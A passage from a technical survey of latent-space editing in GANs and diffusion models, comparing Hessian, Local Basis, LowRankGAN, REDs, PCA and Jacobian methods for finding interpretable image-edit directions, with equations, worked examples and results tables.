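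They also checked the directions that Peebles and colleagues had used the Hessian Penalty to find in a trained BigGAN. All but one of the directions reported as interpretable had more than 95 per cent of their squared length within the span of the ten leading eigenvectors. The directions not reported as interpretable averaged only 10 per cent, close to what one would expect from a random direction. This is good evidence that the interpretable directions lie among the fast axes in this model, but it doesn't show that every direction among the fast axes is interpretable.

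### The near-null space

Many other directions have small eigenvalues, meaning that the measured image change along them is small. Either the generator's output hardly changes, or its pixels change in a way that the image distance does not detect. The second can happen, since Saini and colleagues calculate that the main term of JLD does not change, to first order, along at least 89 per cent of pixel directions. In the image GANs, however, pixel error gave nearly the same spectra as LPIPS, so the generator is probably the main cause.

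Because the slow axes resemble each other from code to code, they form what Wang and Ponce call a "null" space, although its eigenvalues are merely small. If $u$ produces an edit and $n$ lies in this space, then

$$G(z + u + n) \approx G(z + u) .$$

Every edit therefore has many nearly equivalent directions. For example, let $u$ and $n$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose that moving along $n$ doesn't change the image. The directions $(u + 3n)/\sqrt{10}$ and $(u - 3n)/\sqrt{10}$ are 143 degrees apart, yet both produce the same edit as $u$. They only require a longer step, of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ units instead of one. Wang and Ponce regard the direction that needs the shortest step as the purest.

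The angle between two latent directions is therefore a poor measure of whether they change the image in the same way. SeFa's weak match with the supervised smile direction may be better than it looked, because some of the difference between the two may lie along directions that barely affect the face.

Wang and Ponce removed the slow components from directions found by Voynov and Babenko, whose 2020 method trains one network to propose directions and another to tell their effects apart. In PGGAN, they kept only the part of each direction within the 60 fastest of the 512 axes, and the edits looked very similar to the originals. Keeping only the one to three eigenvectors that best matched a direction altered the images more but seemed to preserve the labelled attribute. These are visual comparisons of a few examples. In a separate numerical test with FC6GAN, searching for images that strongly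 activate a chosen unit of a vision network worked as well in 500 dimensions as in all 4,096.

One can't discard the slow axes and then sample freely from the fast ones. Wang and Ponce (2021) explain in the slides for their talk, *The Geometry of Deep Generative Models and Its Applications*, that a typical code in $n$ dimensions has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, spread over all the axes. If a code of that length lies entirely within the fast axes, the image is usually extreme and unrealistic. With 256 dimensions, a code of typical length along a single axis would be 16 standard deviations from the mean.

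### What 185 people saw

To find out whether other people could recognise the changes, Wang and Ponce recruited 185 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Their study included random directions for comparison, unlike the study of SeFa's directions. The images came from PGGAN, BigGAN and StyleGAN2 models of cats and faces.

The participants saw changes along three kinds of axis: the ten leading eigenvectors, random directions perpendicular to the leading 15, and the ten last eigenvectors. In each trial, five randomly chosen images changed along the same axis. Participants first said whether they could see a change and estimated its size from 0 to 100 per cent. They then described any change that the images had in common and said how many of the five shared it. Finally, they rated how similar the five changes were and how hard the change was to describe, both from 1 to 9. The ratings in the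 table come from people who saw a change:

| | Top 10 | Random, perpendicular to top 15 | Bottom 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Size of the change | 70.3% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
| Consistency (9 = most similar) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty (9 = hardest) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The bottom axes were clearly different, since people saw no change about half the time. Their average ratings probably still make them look better than they are, because the averages exclude people who saw no change.

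The top axes had only slightly more consistent effects across the five images than the random directions, by 0.3 points on a nine-point scale, or about a sixth of a standard deviation ($P = 0.006$). They were no easier to describe, with difficulty ratings of 4.91 and 4.82 ($P = 0.5$). The random directions excluded only the 15 fastest axes, so they still contained some that change the image noticeably. In BigGAN's random code, for example, it takes 29 axes to reach 99 per cent.

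Steps along the top axes were 5 to 10 times shorter than those along the random and bottom ones, yet they produced slightly larger visible changes than steps in random directions. With equal steps, the difference between the top and random directions would probably have been much larger. The unequal steps also strengthen the result for the bottom axes, because people often saw no change even after a long step.

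Using longer steps for random directions is reasonable when testing how easy directions are to describe, because an editor can always move a slider further. People found random directions as easy to describe as the leading eigenvectors once the steps were long enough to produce visible changes. The consistency result is harder to interpret because the changes along the top axes looked slightly larger, which may have made them easier to compare, and the longer random steps may have taken some images into regions where the generator behaves differently.

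A fairer test would choose the steps so that every axis changed the image by the same distance. That distance would have to be measured on the finished images, because eigenvalues predict it only for small steps. *Beyond Local Linearity* (Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski, 2026) measured how vision networks responded to random pixel changes of increasing size. In every trained network, the features first moved as far as the pullback metric predicted. With larger changes they moved farther than predicted, and with still larger changes the ratio of actual to predicted movement fell.

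## Whether one direction works everywhere: local directions in StyleGAN2

Wang and Ponce found that the axes along which images change fastest are similar at different points in W space. This suggests that an editor can compute a direction once and apply it to every face, as GANSpace and SeFa do. In 2021, however, Choi and colleagues found that the directions in which StyleGAN2's W space extends change from one face to the next, which limits how well a single straight direction can work.

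### Axes computed at one face

The Local Basis method uses only the mapping network, which turns $z$ into $w$. At a chosen face, it computes the network's Jacobian and takes the left singular vectors $u_i$, which are also the principal components of the $w$ vectors near that face. To edit the face, a user adds a multiple of one of these vectors to $w$.

The singular values indicate how far an edit can safely go. As long as the mapping network is roughly linear, moving $w$ a distance $t$ along $u_i$ corresponds to moving $z$ a distance $t/\sigma_i$ along $v_i$. If $\sigma_i$ is 0.01, one unit in W space requires 100 units in $z$, while a typical $z$ is about 23 units from the origin. The mapping network would almost never produce such a $w$, so the synthesis network was not trained on vectors like it and may turn it into a broken image.

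Many directions in W space have small singular values. In a follow-up paper, *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) found that the 150th singular value was only about 0.5 per cent of the largest. A global direction is a mixture of local axes, in proportions that differ between faces. For faces where much of the direction lies along axes with small singular values, even a short move can leave the region that the synthesis network was trained on.

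### Following the bend

A local axis is also a straight line, so it too leaves this region eventually. Choi and colleagues therefore split a long move of total length $I$ into $N$ pieces and recompute the axes before each one:

1. Compute the Jacobian's singular vectors at the current $z$.
2. For the first piece, choose an axis $u_k$. For later pieces, take the axis that makes the smallest angle with the previous one, reversing its sign if necessary.
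3. Move $z$ a distance $I/(N\sigma)$ along the matching right singular vector, where $\sigma$ is that axis's singular value.
4. Send the new $z$ through the mapping network to get the new $w$.

In the curved example, a straight move of six units from the code $(1, 0)$ ends at a code of about $(2.6, -2.4)$. Moving along two curved pieces of about three units each ends at about $(2.4, 0.2)$, a code that is much more likely to be drawn.

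Choosing the axis by its angle avoids the sudden turns possible in the fixed-rank paths of Ramesh, Choi and LeCun. Local Basis is also much faster because it differentiates only the mapping network. Choi and colleagues left the earlier method out of their main comparison because it took hours to find a direction for one image.

### Moving faces up to 12 units

Choi and colleagues tested how far each method could move a face in W space before the image broke down. They used the first and second directions from GANSpace, SeFa and Local Basis, with path lengths of up to 12. At each length they edited 10,000 images and computed the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a set of images with a reference set. FID runs both sets through an image classifier called Inception and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $C$ of the features in each set. The distance is

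$$\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C_1 + C_2 - 2\,(C_1C_2)^{1/2}\right),$$

which is zero if the means and covariances match.

GANSpace and SeFa had fairly low FIDs for short moves but sharply higher ones for longer moves. At long distances, Local Basis had much lower FIDs than either, even along straight lines. In the published examples, long edits along global directions severely damaged the faces, while edits along curved local paths rarely did.

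The FID comparison probably favours the local method somewhat. A global direction moves all 10,000 faces the same way, so if it makes everyone look male, the FID rises even if every portrait is flawless. The first local axis can change different attributes in different faces, and its sign is arbitrary, so these shifts partly cancel. Moving the same distance in W space also need not change the images by the same amount. However, the damaged example faces show that the global methods handle long moves badly.

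The local edits also looked less entangled. For directions that GANSpace's developers had named, Choi and colleagues found the closest local axis and applied both directions to the same layers. In one example, the GANSpace edit added glasses and also raised the head, while the local edit did not mix these changes. The examples were selected, as in the earlier work.

A curved path can keep images realistic without reliably producing the intended attribute. Choi and colleagues took a direction for "old" from StyleCLIP, a method that finds edits from text. Moving straight along this direction added only wrinkles before the image degraded. They got varied, realistic old faces by following a curved path, choosing the local axis closest to the "old" direction at every step. When they used the "old" direction to choose only the first step, the images stayed good but the faces did not reliably get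 older.

### Measuring the warp

To find out how much the local axes vary, Choi and colleagues compared the subspaces spanned by the first $k$ axes at different faces. Let the columns of $M$ and $M'$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span two such subspaces. The singular values of $M^\top M'$ are the cosines of the $k$ principal angles $\theta_i$ between the subspaces, and the geodesic distance is

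$$d = \sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_k^2}.$$

In the curved example with $k = 1$, the leading output axes at $z_1 = -1$ and $z_1 = 1$ tilt 36 degrees in opposite directions, so the angle between them is 72 degrees.

In StyleGAN2, the distance between the local subspaces at two codes was small when the codes were 0.1 apart in $z$. It was much larger for two random codes, which are typically about 32 apart, but still smaller than the distance between random subspaces. The local axes therefore change gradually but substantially across W space, without becoming completely unrelated. Choi and colleagues concluded that W space is "globally warped".

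GANSpace's subspace was closer to the local subspaces than two random local subspaces were to each other, as one would expect from an average. But it was much farther from them than the local subspaces of nearby codes were from each other, so GANSpace captures only part of the local structure.

They also used a second distance, the projection metric, which gave a similar ordering but depends only on the largest principal angle. In the follow-up, Choi and colleagues showed that two 50-dimensional subspaces that share 49 dimensions can have the same projection distance as two that share none, even though their geodesic distances are about 1.6 and 11.1. The geodesic results are therefore better evidence of how much W space bends.

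### Why the image can still change consistently

This warping is compatible with the mean correlation of 0.89 that Wang and Ponce found in StyleGAN2's W space, because the two results concern different networks. Choi and colleagues studied the mapping network, which determines where the $w$ vectors lie. Wang and Ponce studied the synthesis network and a vision network, which together determine how much the measured image changes when $w$ moves.

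Suppose the mapping network produces the crescent from the curved example, and the rest of the generator doubles the first coordinate. The leading local axis turns 72 degrees between the two sides of the crescent, but the pullback metric on W space is $\mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ everywhere. A given direction therefore has the same effect at every point, although moving in a straight line still leaves the crescent.

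Wang and Ponce's results for $z$ fit this explanation. When they measured the whole path from $z$ to the image features, including the mapping network, the correlation for StyleGAN2 was much lower than in W space. This suggests that much of the variation between codes comes from the mapping network.

The two statistics are also sensitive to different changes. Principal angles give each of the first $k$ axes the same weight. If axes 41 to 50 at one face swap places with axes 51 to 60 at another, the 50-dimensional subspaces have a geodesic distance of about 5, nearly half the maximum. But Wang and Ponce's logarithmic correlation hardly changes if the swapped axes have similar rates.

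Some of the turning may also involve directions that barely affect the image, since Wang and Ponce showed that two directions at a large angle to each other can produce nearly the same edit. This can't explain all of the turning, because moving far along a global direction visibly damages faces. A global direction can therefore have a fairly consistent effect over short distances and still fail over long ones.

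### How many local axes matter

Local Basis returns 512 axes for each face, most of which change $w$ very little. In their follow-up, Choi and colleagues estimated how many are worth examining. They modeled the Jacobian as a low-rank matrix plus random Gaussian noise, which adds about the same amount to every squared singular value. Their algorithm tests the squared singular values from largest to smallest and stops at the first one that noise alone could plausibly produce. The local dimension is the number of values before that one.

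The test gave more than 200 dimensions when applied directly, because many singular values are so close to zero that they make the estimated noise too low. The researchers therefore discarded every squared singular value below a chosen fraction of the largest before applying the test. With this fraction set to 0.01, the estimate at one face was 44 dimensions. Edits along these 44 axes changed attributes such as gender, skin colour and age, while edits along much later axes made only minor changes.

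The estimate of 44 depends heavily on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.01 on the squared singular values removes every axis whose singular value is less than a tenth of the largest, before the statistical test begins. The researchers tried cutoffs from 0.0005 to 0.01, and lower cutoffs gave higher estimates. They interpret the result as an upper bound on the number of meaningful edits, since an axis can change the image without changing anything that people have a word for.

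As a check, they moved $w$ two units along each axis and searched for a $z$ that the mapping network would turn into the new vector. The closest match got worse for later axes, so these moves tend to leave the region that the network can reach. The error began to rise faster near the estimate made with a cutoff of 0.005.

Choi and colleagues also used the dimension estimates to compare the layers of the mapping network. They defined a layer's Distortion as the average distance between local subspaces at random codes divided by the average distance at nearby codes, after adjusting for the number of dimensions. Layers with more Distortion had a larger gap between the FIDs of GANSpace and Local Basis, with correlations of 0.98 for a cat model and 0.81 and 0.70 for two face models. Each correlation is based on at most eight layers. W space, the output of the last layer, was among the least distorted,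 so a global direction should work better there than in most earlier layers.

### Averaging the local axes

If local axes vary around a common pattern, their average should be a good global direction. In *Finding the Global Semantic Representation in GAN through Fréchet Mean*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2022) tested this with the local axes of 1,000 random codes. They first found the subspace with the smallest sum of squared geodesic distances to the local subspaces. They then rotated the axes within it to match the local axes as closely as possible. This second step also works on the subspaces from GANSpace and SeFa.

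The table shows the results for StyleGAN2 faces. The FID is for 50,000 faces moved two units along one comparable direction from each method. DCI measures how well individual axes match the attributes recognised by 40 classifiers, and higher is better:

| Global directions | FID | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Average of local axes | 7.49 | 0.350 |
| GANSpace | 8.90 | 0.312 |
| GANSpace, rotated | 8.63 | 0.336 |
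| SeFa | 11.79 | 0.307 |
| SeFa, rotated | 7.89 | 0.337 |

SeFa improved the most from rotation, which changed its axes but not its subspace. Apparently the subspace was already quite good but the individual axes were not. The averaged axes are still straight lines, though, and this test moved each face only two units.

### Editing one region of the image

In 2021, *Low-Rank Subspaces in GANs*, by Zhu, Feng and colleagues, introduced LowRankGAN, which also uses the Jacobian, but to look for edits to one part of an image. It separates the pixels inside a chosen region from those outside and computes $J^\top J$ for each group. It then splits each matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, and treats the sparse part as noise. The leading singular vectors of the region's low-rank part are the candidate edits.

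An edit that closes the eyes may also change the hair. To prevent this, the method removes the part of the edit $v$ that affects the rest of the image. If the columns of $B_1$ are the directions that change the outside pixels, the corrected edit is

$$p = (I - B_1B_1^\top)\,v .$$

For example, if $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the outside pixels respond only to the second coordinate, then removing that coordinate gives $p = (0.8, 0)$. Removing every direction that affects the outside pixels can make an edit impossible, since a mouth can hardly open without moving the chin. Zhu and colleagues therefore allow some directions with a small effect outside the region.

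The projection reduced the mean squared change outside the edited region from 0.0014 to 0.00099 when closing the eyes, and from 0.00063 to 0.00020 when closing the mouth. It also lowered the FID in both cases. When 12 students with a background in computer vision compared smile edits, they gave 56 per cent of their votes to LowRankGAN, 38 per cent to SeFa and 5 per cent to GANSpace.

The directions also worked on other images. Zhu and colleagues computed a direction for closing the eyes from a single face and applied it to 10,000 faces with open eyes. About 90 per cent then had closed eyes, according to a segmentation network that counted visible eye pixels. A direction computed at one code can therefore work almost everywhere, especially if the edited region is so small that few changes are possible. But the method could not easily close one eye and leave the other open.

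The split into low-rank and sparse parts is less well supported. When Choi and colleagues applied it to the mapping network and gradually removed more of the matrix as noise, the estimated rank kept falling until the removed part had more than half the norm of the original matrix, so the method did not identify a natural number of dimensions there. *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (2024) and *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) applied Jacobians of image regions to diffusion models.

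### Holding chosen features fixed

Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, in *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, extended this idea in 2022 from regions to any differentiable features. A user might want to change a person's hair without changing their identity, for example. Let $J_c$ be the Jacobian of the features that should change and $J_f$ that of the features that should stay fixed. The method looks for a small step $\delta$ of a given length that makes

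$$\delta^\top J_c^\top J_c\,\delta \;\text{ as large as possible, while }\; \delta^\top J_f^\top J_f\,\delta \approx 0 .$$

This is close to maximising the ratio of the two quantities, called a Rayleigh quotient. ReSeFa maximises this ratio for pixels inside and outside a box. If a step does not change the fixed features, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. REDs instead restricts the search to directions that hardly affect the fixed features, then finds the eigenvectors of $J_c^\top J_c$ within that subspace. A setting controls how much the fixed features may change.

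For faces, Balakrishnan and colleagues represented identity by 512 numbers from a face recognition network, hairstyle by the pixels of the hair, and geometry by the positions of 468 facial landmarks. REDs finds directions without labels for the generated images, but it relies indirectly on human labels through networks such as the face recogniser.

An experiment with 50 starting faces compared straight paths with paths whose allowed directions were recomputed at every step. The recomputed paths preserved identity better and changed the hair or landmarks just as much. In the living-room examples shown, they also preserved a chosen piece of furniture better than LowRankGAN did, although the furniture sometimes still moved or changed style.

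Each step is slow because estimating the Jacobians requires 513 images in StyleGAN2. For faces, this took 15 to 50 seconds on a data-centre graphics card without parallel processing. The method also failed more often than a global direction when changing gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that global directions are better for attributes that are discrete or nearly so, such as wearing glasses. A tiny step may have almost no effect on whether a face has glasses, so the local derivative contains little information about how to add them.

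### New axes need new names

The main drawback of local methods is the human effort they require. A person has to interpret ten global directions only once, but ten local axes at each of 1,000 faces would take 10,000 judgments. Choi and colleagues found their examples of Local Basis edits by manual inspection. Nearby codes have similar axes, but the researchers tested this only up to a distance of 0.5 in $z$, while two random codes are typically 32 apart. A name given to an axis at one face may therefore be wrong at another.

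Choi and colleagues chose the local axis closest to a global GANSpace direction that already had a name. This saves work but finds only attributes that someone has already named. LowRankGAN reduces the work differently. Choosing the eye region narrows the possible meanings of a direction, and the resulting direction works on most other faces. Someone still has to look at an edited image to see that the direction closes the eyes.

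## PCA and the Jacobian compared in a diffusion model's bottleneck

In StyleGAN2, the GANSpace components and the Local Basis axes both describe how the mapping network spreads out $w$, GANSpace on average and Local Basis near a single face. In 2023, Haas and colleagues applied PCA and the Jacobian to the bottleneck activations of a diffusion model, called its h-space. PCA mostly changed the whole face, for example its pose or apparent age, while the Jacobian's singular vectors changed the eyes, mouth or eyebrows. The edits differ because in h-space PCA measures how much the activations vary between images, while the Jacobian measures how strongly the rest of the network responds when they change.

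### Why edit at the bottleneck

Kwon and colleagues, who proposed h-space, first considered making edits elsewhere in the diffusion model, in the starting noise $x_T$ or the noise estimate $\varepsilon_\theta$. Earlier attempts to push $x_T$ towards a text description had distorted the image or changed the wrong thing.

Shifting the noise estimate has almost no effect, because the shift nearly cancels itself. One DDIM step computes

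$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_\theta .$$

The fraction is the model's current estimate of the clean image, and the last term puts most of the noise back. If $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.5025$, adding $\Delta$ to the noise estimate changes the first term by $-0.709\,\Delta$ and the last by $+0.705\,\Delta$. The two changes nearly cancel, leaving less than one per cent of either. These remainders could still add up over many steps, but when Kwon and colleagues edited the noise estimate in both terms, the final image looked the same as without the edit. They therefore used the edited estimate only in the first term and kept the original in the last.

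Even with this correction, the noise estimate was a poor place to edit. Kwon and colleagues used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, to optimise an offset that made one face smile. When they applied such offsets to other faces, the one for the bottleneck activations made those faces smile too, while the one for the noise estimate distorted them.

Several further tests support treating h-space as roughly linear. Averaging the offsets for 20 images gave almost the same edit as using each image's own offset. Reversing an offset reversed the change, although training never used negative offsets. Adding the offsets for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" produced all three changes at once. A single offset averaged over the timesteps worked about as well as a separate one for each timestep. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion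 Models* (2023) also reported that the directions it found by training a network act alike across images and timesteps.

*CASL* (2026) still uses this layer, an 8×8 grid with 512 channels, partly because skip connections do not feed directly into it. But they do feed into the layers after it, so an edit at the bottleneck can't control everything in the image. This is why the backgrounds stayed in place when Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two portraits. It also fits Kwon and colleagues' report that their edits seldom changed the overall style or objects at the edge of the picture.

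### PCA at every timestep

The activations $h_t$ are different at every step of the generation, so a direction in h-space consists of one vector per timestep. To find such directions with PCA, Haas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Generate many images and record $h_t$ at each timestep.
2. Run PCA separately on the activations from each timestep.
3. Join the first components from all the timesteps into one direction, the second components into another, and so on.
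4. To edit an image, generate it again and add a multiple of the matching component at each timestep.

At one timestep the covariance matrix would have $32{,}768^2$ entries, or about 1.1 billion. Haas and colleagues used incremental PCA, which processes the samples in batches and does not need the full matrix.

Joining the components by rank is a practical choice, but the algebra does not guarantee that it will work, since a component's sign or rank can change from one timestep to the next. Kwon and colleagues found that one offset works at all timesteps, which makes joining by rank plausible, at least for components whose variances are well separated.

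### The Jacobian at one image

The Jacobian method needs only one image. At each timestep, Haas and colleagues take

$$J_t = \frac{\partial\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, h_t)}{\partial h_t},$$

with the noisy image $x_t$ held fixed, and find the leading right singular vectors with the block version of power iteration described earlier. These are the unit steps in h-space that change the noise estimate most.

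They are also the steps that change the estimate of the clean image most at that timestep. With $x_t$ fixed, the clean estimate changes by $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ times the change in the noise estimate. This factor is the same for every direction, so both estimates rank the directions in the same order. However, the ranking is based on pixel distance and doesn't account for how later denoising steps amplify or undo a change.

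A user who wants to edit only one region can add a mask $m$, which is 1 for the pixels in that region and 0 elsewhere. The method then looks for the leading eigenvectors of

$$J_t^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\,J_t ,$$

so only changes inside the region count. In practice this means multiplying the noise estimate by the mask before taking the two derivatives, and the full matrix is again unnecessary.

For example, suppose one step produces a squared change of 1 in the mouth region and 9 elsewhere, while another produces 4 in the mouth region and none elsewhere. The first step ranks higher without a mask, at 10 to 4, but the second ranks higher with a mask over the mouth, at 4 to 1. A step that produced 5 inside the mask and 50 outside would rank above both, because the mask only excludes outside changes from the score and does not penalise them. LowRankGAN deals with this by also removing the part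 of an edit that affects the rest of the image.

### Whole-face edits and local edits

Haas (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Faces and Expressions*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, shows examples from both methods:

| | PCA | Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed | many | one image |
| Ranks directions by | variance of the activations | change in the noise estimate per unit step |
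| Example edits | pose, age, gender, smile | opening the eyes, gaze, opening the mouth, mouth shape, eyebrows, frown |

The smile was the only localised change that Haas and colleagues observed among the PCA directions.

At first sight the Jacobian's results are surprising. Turning a head changes far more pixels than opening the eyes, so one might expect pose to rank first. But the Jacobian ranks changes per unit step in h-space, and a visible head turn may require a much longer step than a change to the eyes. Some made-up numbers show how this can reverse the order:

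| Attribute | Standard deviation between faces | Output change per unit step | Output change for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head pose | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Eye opening | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PCA uses only the first column of numbers and ranks pose above the eyes, while the Jacobian uses only the second and reverses that order. Pose also ranks higher in the last column, which combines the other two.

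PCA and the Jacobian method can find different directions here because the covariance identity applies to PCA on a function's *outputs*, when its inputs vary equally in all directions. Haas and colleagues ran PCA on the *inputs* of the function they differentiated, and these do not vary equally in all directions. If the activations have covariance $C$ and the rest of the network is nearly linear, varying $h_t$ alone produces noise estimates with covariance $J C J^\top$. PCA finds the eigenvectors of $C$, while the Jacobian method finds those of $J^\top J$. SeFa and GANSpace differ in StyleGAN for the same reason.

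PCA also favours differences that are large and common among the sampled images. Portraits show people of many ages with their heads at many angles, but nearly everyone has their eyes open, so eye opening contributes little variance, however strongly the network responds to it. Smiles are local too, but many faces in celebrity photographs have one and many don't, which may be why PCA found them. The Jacobian doesn't depend on how often an attribute varies across images, so it can find a direction that closes the eyes of one face even if few other faces have closed eyes.

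Holding $x_t$ fixed when computing the Jacobian may also favour directions that make local changes to the image. Partway through generation, $x_t$ already contains the outline of the head, and the skip connections carry that outline past the bottleneck. A small change at the bottleneck can therefore alter an eyelid but can't easily turn the head. Testing this would require comparing the singular vectors with and without the skip connections' contribution.

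### Using one face's direction on another

Although the Jacobian directions come from a single image, Haas and colleagues found that directions for the eyes, mouth and eyebrows also worked on other faces. This is expected if the same offset has the same effect on different samples, as Kwon and colleagues reported. It probably also helps that the photographs are aligned, so the mouth occupies roughly the same cells of the 8×8 grid in every portrait. Each cell corresponds to a 32×32 block of the 256×256 image.

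This makes directions easier to name than with Local Basis. A person can look at one edited face, call the direction "open mouth", and reuse it. However, the singular vector of the same rank at the next face may change something else, as it did in Ramesh and colleagues' GAN. The evidence is also only example faces, whereas a similar claim for LowRankGAN was tested on 10,000 faces.

### Random directions

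As a control for PCA, Haas and colleagues moved the activations the same distance in random directions. The random moves did not produce comparable changes, as one would expect if a few of the 32,768 dimensions hold much more variance than the rest.

Comparing directions at equal distances is a demanding test for random directions, as it would have been in Wang and Ponce's study. When Kwon and colleagues tried random offsets as long as their smile offset, the images stayed realistic, with small changes or some change of meaning. At triple the length, the images still looked realistic but changed in many visible ways. The control used by Haas and colleagues therefore shows that the principal components are unusually effective for their length, but not that a longer random step would be harder to interpret.

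### A conflicting result for PCA

Park, Kwon and colleagues also tried PCA in h-space at about the same time, in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023), but had little success. They used 1,000 generated images of faces. The PCA directions mainly changed the colours, and altered expression, rotation and age somewhat, but with severe distortion or entanglement. Park and colleagues concluded that the principal axes of collected activations may be poor directions.

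Haas suggests that the difference comes from how the two groups defined h-space. Park and colleagues summed each channel over its 64 grid positions to make their Jacobian small enough to compute, reducing 32,768 numbers to 512, while Haas and colleagues kept all 32,768.

Summing over the grid removes information about position, which some edits need. If a channel is active on the left in one image and equally active on the right in another, its sum is the same in both. A direction computed from the sums can raise or lower a channel across the whole picture, which is closer to what a colour change requires, but it can't move activity from one side to the other, as a head turn presumably requires. This explanation fits the results well, but neither group ran the test that would settle it, which is PCA on both the summed and unsummed activations in the same model.

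The groups may also have handled the timesteps differently. Haas and colleagues analysed each timestep separately. Park and colleagues write of "simply collecting every" activation, which could mean that they mixed the timesteps. If so, the leading components would partly describe how activations change during generation, which has nothing to do with the person in the portrait.

Both groups also had a reason to favor their own method. Haas and colleagues proposed using PCA, while Park and colleagues used it as a baseline. Haas and colleagues write that "many" of the PCA directions have an interpretable meaning, which doesn't specify what share of the leading ones do.

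### Churches and bedrooms

Haas and colleagues' methods worked much less well outside portraits. Haas reports that in preliminary experiments with diffusion models trained on churches and bedrooms, the methods did not convincingly find semantic directions. Haas attributes this to the images being less structured than faces.

This lack of structure could cause trouble for both methods. The cell of the 8×8 grid that holds the mouth in one portrait holds it in most others, but in bedroom photographs the same cell may hold a lamp, a window or part of the bed. PCA compares activations position by position, so the variance at that cell mixes many unrelated differences. A Jacobian direction that changes the lamp in one bedroom might have a quite different effect in another.

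The bottleneck can support edits of churches and bedrooms even though the unsupervised methods failed to find good ones there, so the choice of space does not fully explain their failure. Kwon and colleagues had used it to turn churches into temples and factories and to make bedrooms look like hotel rooms. But they had text descriptions to guide them, and they trained a small network to compute a new offset from each image's own activations, so their edits could vary between images instead of being one fixed vector. SeFa did find recognisable directions for churches without labels, but in StyleGAN, where the code has no spatial positions.

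Both methods also depend on the U-Net's bottleneck, as Haas points out, so they do not carry over directly to diffusion transformers.

### Choosing the names first

Haas and colleagues write that the effects of the directions these unsupervised methods find "must be interpreted manually". They therefore also developed a supervised method, in which a classifier supplies the directions' names.

They generate random faces, record the bottleneck activations, and run each face through a classifier for the 40 yes-or-no attributes of the CelebA dataset. For an attribute such as eyeglasses, the direction at timestep $t$ is

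$$n_t = \bar h_t^{\,+} - \bar h_t^{\,-},$$

the average activation of faces that have the attribute minus the average of those that don't. A second network estimates the head's yaw, pitch and roll. A labelled set of real photographs can take the place of the generated faces and the classifier.

Each direction now has a name before anyone looks at an edit, but the method can find only the attributes on its list. For example, it cannot find gaze direction, which the Jacobian revealed, because that is not one of CelebA's 40 attributes. *SCALEX* (2025) describes the same choice in other work on h-space, which often relies on trained classifiers, optimisation for chosen attributes or manual inspection.

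### Removing one attribute from another's direction

A direction named for one attribute can also change others. The eyeglasses direction, for example, also made people look older. Haas attributes this to the correlation between age and glasses in the training photographs, which Shen and Zhou had also given as the cause of entanglement in SeFa.

A small example shows how the difference of averages picks up the correlation. Suppose that half of 100 faces are older and half are younger, and that 20 of the older people and 5 of the younger ones wear glasses. Let $g$ be the true change in the activations for glasses and $a$ the true change for age. Of the people with glasses, 20 out of 25 (80 per cent) are older, compared with 30 out of 75 (40 per cent) of those without. If the two changes simply add, the eyeglasses direction is

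$$n_1 = g + (0.8 - 0.4)\,a = g + 0.4\,a .$$

So a step that adds glasses also adds 40 per cent of the change from young to old.

To reduce such entanglement, Haas and colleagues use a projection that the developers of InterFaceGAN had used in StyleGAN. If $n_1$ is the direction to clean and $n_2$ the direction whose effect should go, the new direction is

$$n_{1\perp 2} = n_1 - \frac{\langle n_1, n_2\rangle}{\langle n_2, n_2\rangle}\, n_2 ,$$

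which is perpendicular to $n_2$. (The thesis prints $n_1$ in place of $n_2$ in the last fraction and after it, which would only change the length of $n_1$.) The same idea extends to several unwanted attributes. If they are not perpendicular to each other, one has to remove the whole subspace they span, because subtracting them one at a time can bring part of an earlier one back.

Haas and colleagues used CLIP to measure the effect of projection. Edits along the original directions also changed CLIP's scores for other attributes, and projection reduced these side effects. In the published images, the projected directions for age and gender each change one attribute with much less effect on the other. Like the diffusion model, CLIP learned from images in which attributes occur together, so its scores are not a perfectly independent check.

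Projection works best if the direction one removes is itself clean. In the example with 100 faces, it is not. Glasses are more common among older people (40 per cent) than among younger ones (10 per cent), so the age direction is $n_2 = a + 0.3\,g$. If $a$ and $g$ are perpendicular and equally long, the projection gives

$$n_{1\perp 2} \approx 0.81\,(g - 0.3\,a).$$

Moving along this direction adds glasses and makes the person look somewhat *younger*. The side effect has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.3 of the full age change and reversed. Subtracting $0.4\,n_2$ instead would leave $0.88\,g$, a pure eyeglasses direction, which is not perpendicular to $n_2$ because $n_2$ contains some of the glasses change.

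The number 0.4 comes from the classifier's labels. In this example, a linear regression that fits the activations to both attributes at once would separate the attributes, while differences of averages and a projection do not. The regression would fail if every older person in the sample wore glasses and no younger person did, because the activations would then contain nothing to tell the two changes apart.

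## Directions in the noisy image and in the prompt of text-to-image models

Haas and colleagues edited an image by changing the bottleneck activations at every timestep. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) instead changed the noisy image $x_t$ at only one timestep, and used the bottleneck only to choose the change. Later methods search for directions in the prompt, the text describing the desired image, and so also work on generators that have no bottleneck.

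### From the noisy image to the bottleneck

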